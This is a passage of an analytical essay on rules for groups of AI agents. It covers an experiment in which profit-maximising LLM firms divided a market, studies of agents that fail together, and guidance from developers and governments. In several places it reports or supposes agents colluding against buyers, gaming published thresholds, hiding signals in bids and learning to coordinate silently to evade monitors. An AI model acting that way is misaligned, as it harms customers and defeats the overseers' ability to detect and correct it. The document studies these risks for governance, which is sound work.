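The researchers measured collusion by concentration and specialisation. *Concentration* is the sum of the squares of the two firms' shares of a product, so it is 0.5 if the shares are equal and 1 if one firm makes all of it. *Specialisation* is the standard deviation of a firm's two outputs divided by their mean, which is 0 if the outputs are equal and 1 if the firm makes only one product. The researchers compared both with their values in the competitive equilibrium, about 0.54 and 0.27, and combined them into a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe).

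| | No rule | Ban in each prompt | Institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Concentration above the competitive level | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Specialisation above the competitive level | 137% | 125% | 27% |

The specialisation figures are for the more specialised firm in each run. The institution lowered the average score by 1.28 standard deviations compared with no rule, and by 1.21 compared with the ban. Scores fell in all six pairs. The ban had inconsistent effects and made little difference on average. It lowered the score for two copies of Grok from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for two copies of GPT-5 Mini from 2.93 to 3.60.

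The institution acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspending firms 12 times. The threat of penalties alone was therefore not enough to make most firms comply from the start.

### What the institution improved

The experiment's main weakness is that the institution monitored the same two things the researchers used to measure success. Its notices also advised the firms to "diversify across commodities", which directly lowers the collusion score. The results show that notices and fines can make agents spread their production more evenly, but not that buyers benefited.

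Firms can specialise even when prices are low. In the earlier study, firms often made about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. Total output of each product is then 85 units and the price is 57.5, below the competitive price of about 63. This would still score as severe collusion, because each firm's specialisation is more than three times the competitive level.

The profit figures raise the same doubt. Without rules, the two firms together earned an average of 79,829 per run, about 27.6 times what they would earn in one competitive round. Runs lasted at least 25 rounds, so the firms earned at most about 11 per cent more than they would have under competition, and less than the competitive level if there were 28 rounds or more. Full market division would have earned them 25 per cent more than competition. Profits were lower with the institution, but fines account for part of that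 drop.

This may help explain why the ban seems so weak here, even though a ban on collusion made GPT-5-mini cut its prices almost to cost in the experiment by Keppo and colleagues. An agent that responds to a ban by producing more of its main product lowers the price but remains highly specialised, or becomes even more so.

The comparison also does not show which features of the institution mattered. The institution gave firms feedback every round, specific advice and fines, while the ban was a fixed text. A version with notices but no fines would show how much the fines contributed. The researchers had also tuned the institution's settings in preliminary runs. They acknowledge that firms might learn to get around fixed thresholds, and that testing only two firms that cannot talk to each other is narrow.

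The experiment suggests that agents told to maximise profit comply more closely with a rule against dividing the market when someone checks the joint result and penalises violations. It provides little evidence about how to word such a rule, because the ban and the institution both prohibited dividing the market.

### Certifying agents that fail together

Whoever writes a rule for a group also needs to know how reliably the group follows it. A common shortcut is to test each agent separately and multiply the results, which is valid only if the agents fail independently. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested that assumption in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*. Their contracts are lists of conditions that an agent must meet before and during a task, with a way to recover from minor violations.

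In 18,000 tasks, one agent handed work to another, and fixed rules determined whether each had met its contract. When both agents were copies of the same small Mistral model, both failed in 90 per cent of the tasks where at least one did. Joint failures were less common when the second agent used a different model, but choosing one from another company brought no significant further improvement.

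Suppose a writer and a reviewer each fail 10 per cent of the time. If their failures were independent, both would fail 1 per cent of the time. If both fail in 90 per cent of the cases where at least one does, they fail together about 9.5 per cent of the time, so the reviewer is almost useless as a safeguard. But if a task needs both agents to succeed, shared failures help, because both succeed about 89.5 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent under independence.

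A minimum success rate for the group can be calculated without assuming anything about how the agents' failures are related, but it is often too low to be useful. If four agents each succeed on 90 per cent of tasks, all four succeed on at least 60 per cent, because their failures can affect at most 40 per cent. If each succeeds on only 75 per cent, the minimum is zero.

Bhardwaj and colleagues instead measure how often agents succeed in the same tasks. Four agents have 16 possible combinations of success and failure. Using linear programming, a standard optimisation method, they consider every set of probabilities for these combinations that fits the measurements, allowing for sampling error, and take the lowest resulting reliability of the whole system as the guarantee. In a test with four agents, measuring 14 quantities rather than 10 raised the guarantee from about 25 to 41 per cent.

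A guarantee of 41 per cent is too low for most purposes, but it doesn't rest on a false assumption. Someone has to observe the agents working together to calculate it, and changing the model in any of the four roles could make the measurements out of date. The guarantee also depends on what the contracts contain. In the news task where one agent's code ranked the most misleading articles first, every agent might have met a contract that covered only its own part. The certificate can show how often the parts succeed together, but someone still has to specify what the finished program must do.

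### What developers have written

The best-known documents that AI developers use to guide their models mainly address how a single model should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends Claude to have, and says that Anthropic wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". An evaluator can assess these virtues in a single agent, even when they concern how it treats others.

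OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) instructs its models to obey users and developers except for certain categories of harmful request. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that a "chain of command" determines which instructions the models follow when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict.

This is a priority rule, which the three coding agents lacked, but it ranks only the instructions that one model receives. Each agent could have applied it correctly and still been in conflict with the others. Resolving the conflict would require a rule that ranks instructions given to different agents.

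Some clauses mention other agents without being relational. One agent can follow "Do not help a colleague disable monitoring" whatever the others do. "If two of you need the same file, the one that asked first gets it" is relational, because it works only if both agents follow it. A developer is well placed to write relational clauses because it can train every copy of its model on the same text. Such a clause would then work among those copies, but not with another company's agents unless that company adopted it too.

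### What governments and their advisers have written

Official guidance addresses groups of agents more directly. An international AI safety meeting hosted by Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing agents. One is *multi-agent stability*, meaning resilience to failures that arise from interactions between agents, such as feedback loops and spreading errors. Under this principle, developers should set rules for how agents delegate work and share information. Organisations that use the agents should test them together, even if each has passed a safety evaluation. Where separate systems share models or tools, several parties are responsible for testing across them. This is one of the newer principles, and methods for applying it are still immature.

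*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, examines who can act in each situation. It distinguishes three levels of common governance.

| Level | Who governs the agents | Who can impose a rule on the group |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation | That organisation |
| Federated | Several organisations under shared terms | The parties to the agreement, or the platform that sets the terms |
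| Open | No common authority | Nobody; participants can only adopt shared standards voluntarily |

A company whose own agents share an account at a model provider is at the first level and can set a limit itself. Sellers on an online marketplace are at the second level. Each seller controls its own agent, but the marketplace can require all of them to accept monitoring and can suspend those that break its terms. According to the Australian report, the monitoring requirement has to come from the shared terms because sellers profit from collusion and have little reason to monitor themselves.

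For shared resources, the report suggests prices, quotas or rationing, together with automatic "circuit breakers" that slow or stop all use when the total becomes too high. It recommends hiding the exact trigger from the agents so that they cannot exploit it. *Institutional AI*, by contrast, makes its whole rulebook public. Agents can be deterred only by penalties they know about, but a published threshold encourages them to stay just below it. The two approaches can be combined, and the notices in the market experiment came close to doing so, since they listed the kinds of conduct the institution monitored and the possible penalties, but no numerical thresholds.

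### Who has the authority, and who can see enough

One fair objection is that rules for the group are easiest to impose where they are least needed. A single company can already coordinate its own agents, while rival firms and nations have no shared authority over them.

The best reply is that the amount of authority required depends on the failure. A convention, such as which side of the road to use, may need only a published standard, and the two nations in the cyber crisis need only reliable assurance about each other's systems. The parties to a contract write the terms themselves, so they need no outside author, but someone must still enforce the payments. The group needs penalties or payments that its members cannot escape only when an agent gains by breaking the rule, as in the booking game or a price cartel. A marketplace or national regulator can often provide them. The objection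 still holds for agents that meet on the open internet under different legal systems.

Even someone with authority may not be able to see what the group is doing. Each company's records normally cover only its own systems, and commercial secrecy makes it hard to test rival companies' agents together. The Australian report proposes giving agents identities that others can verify, and having each company sign the records of its agents' actions and add them to a shared log that nobody can secretly alter. Signing does not prove that a record is true, but it makes the company answerable for it.

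Some rules need much less information. A program can enforce a limit on the lake's total catch without knowing why any agent fishes, and the institution in the market experiment used only public outputs and market shares. Where possible, a rule should apply to a result that the enforcer can measure.

Price collusion is harder to detect, because public results can look the same whether or not sellers are coordinating. A firm may specialise, for example, because it makes one product more cheaply. A stricter monitor would miss less collusion but punish more innocent firms. Agents might also hide signals in the timing or size of their bids. Larger penalties can make up for a low chance of detection, but they do more harm to firms punished by mistake.

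### Better cooperation and better cartels

The tools that help agents cooperate can also help them harm outsiders. Suppose the umbrella shops sign a contract under which a shop that charges 6 pays the other 10. If the other shop charges 8, charging 6 brings 40 − 10 = 30, less than the 36 from also charging 8. If the other shop charges 6, charging 8 brings 24 + 10 = 34, more than the 32 from also charging 6. Both shops therefore charge 8, with no need for a price war. This outcome is a success under the theorem about contracts, which includes only the rewards of the agents in the game.

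Including the people affected in the requirement would be a better solution than making agents worse at cooperating, which would also bring back the failures in the booking and route games. A marketplace could allow contracts about delivery times but prohibit any that mention prices, or a regulator could veto contracts on the customers' behalf. The shops would then need the regulator's consent, so they could no longer gain by shifting the cost to their customers without compensating them.

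Unlike silent price matching, a written contract that penalizes undercutting is also an explicit agreement that an inspector can read. This advantage disappears if agents can make contracts in private, so a platform that lets agents make binding contracts should record the terms and check them before they take effect.

### Governance or specification?

The last objection is that rules for the group are just governance. Fines, contracts and market regulators existed long before AI agents, and people don't consider competition law part of a shopkeeper's objective. On this view, developers should specify each agent properly and leave the rest to institutions.

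The market experiment gives this view some support. The ban and the institution prohibited the same conduct, and the large difference in their effects came from monitoring, advice and penalties, which are all part of governance. A relational specification that nobody enforces may achieve very little when agents profit from ignoring it.

But an institution cannot enforce a requirement that nobody has stated. Human regulators can rely on broad terms such as "restraint of trade" and let courts work out the details over years. A program that checks outputs every round needs explicit rules for which combinations are unacceptable, how long they must last and what happens next. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had to write these rules in machine-readable form. They chose to measure specialisation instead of prices, and that choice of specification determined what the institution achieved, which better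 enforcement would not have corrected.

Training may also make the boundary less clear. *Institutional AI* suggests using an institution's warnings, fines and records of recovery as feedback to train agents, so that a rule for the group would shape each agent's behaviour. Agents trained this way might follow the rule even when nobody monitors them, or they might learn to avoid only what the institution can detect. The Australian report warns that monitoring agents' messages for open collusion could have this second effect, because agents penalised for what they write could learn to coordinate silently. Developers who train agents on an institution's penalties would therefore need to test them with measures not used in training, such as the prices customers pay.
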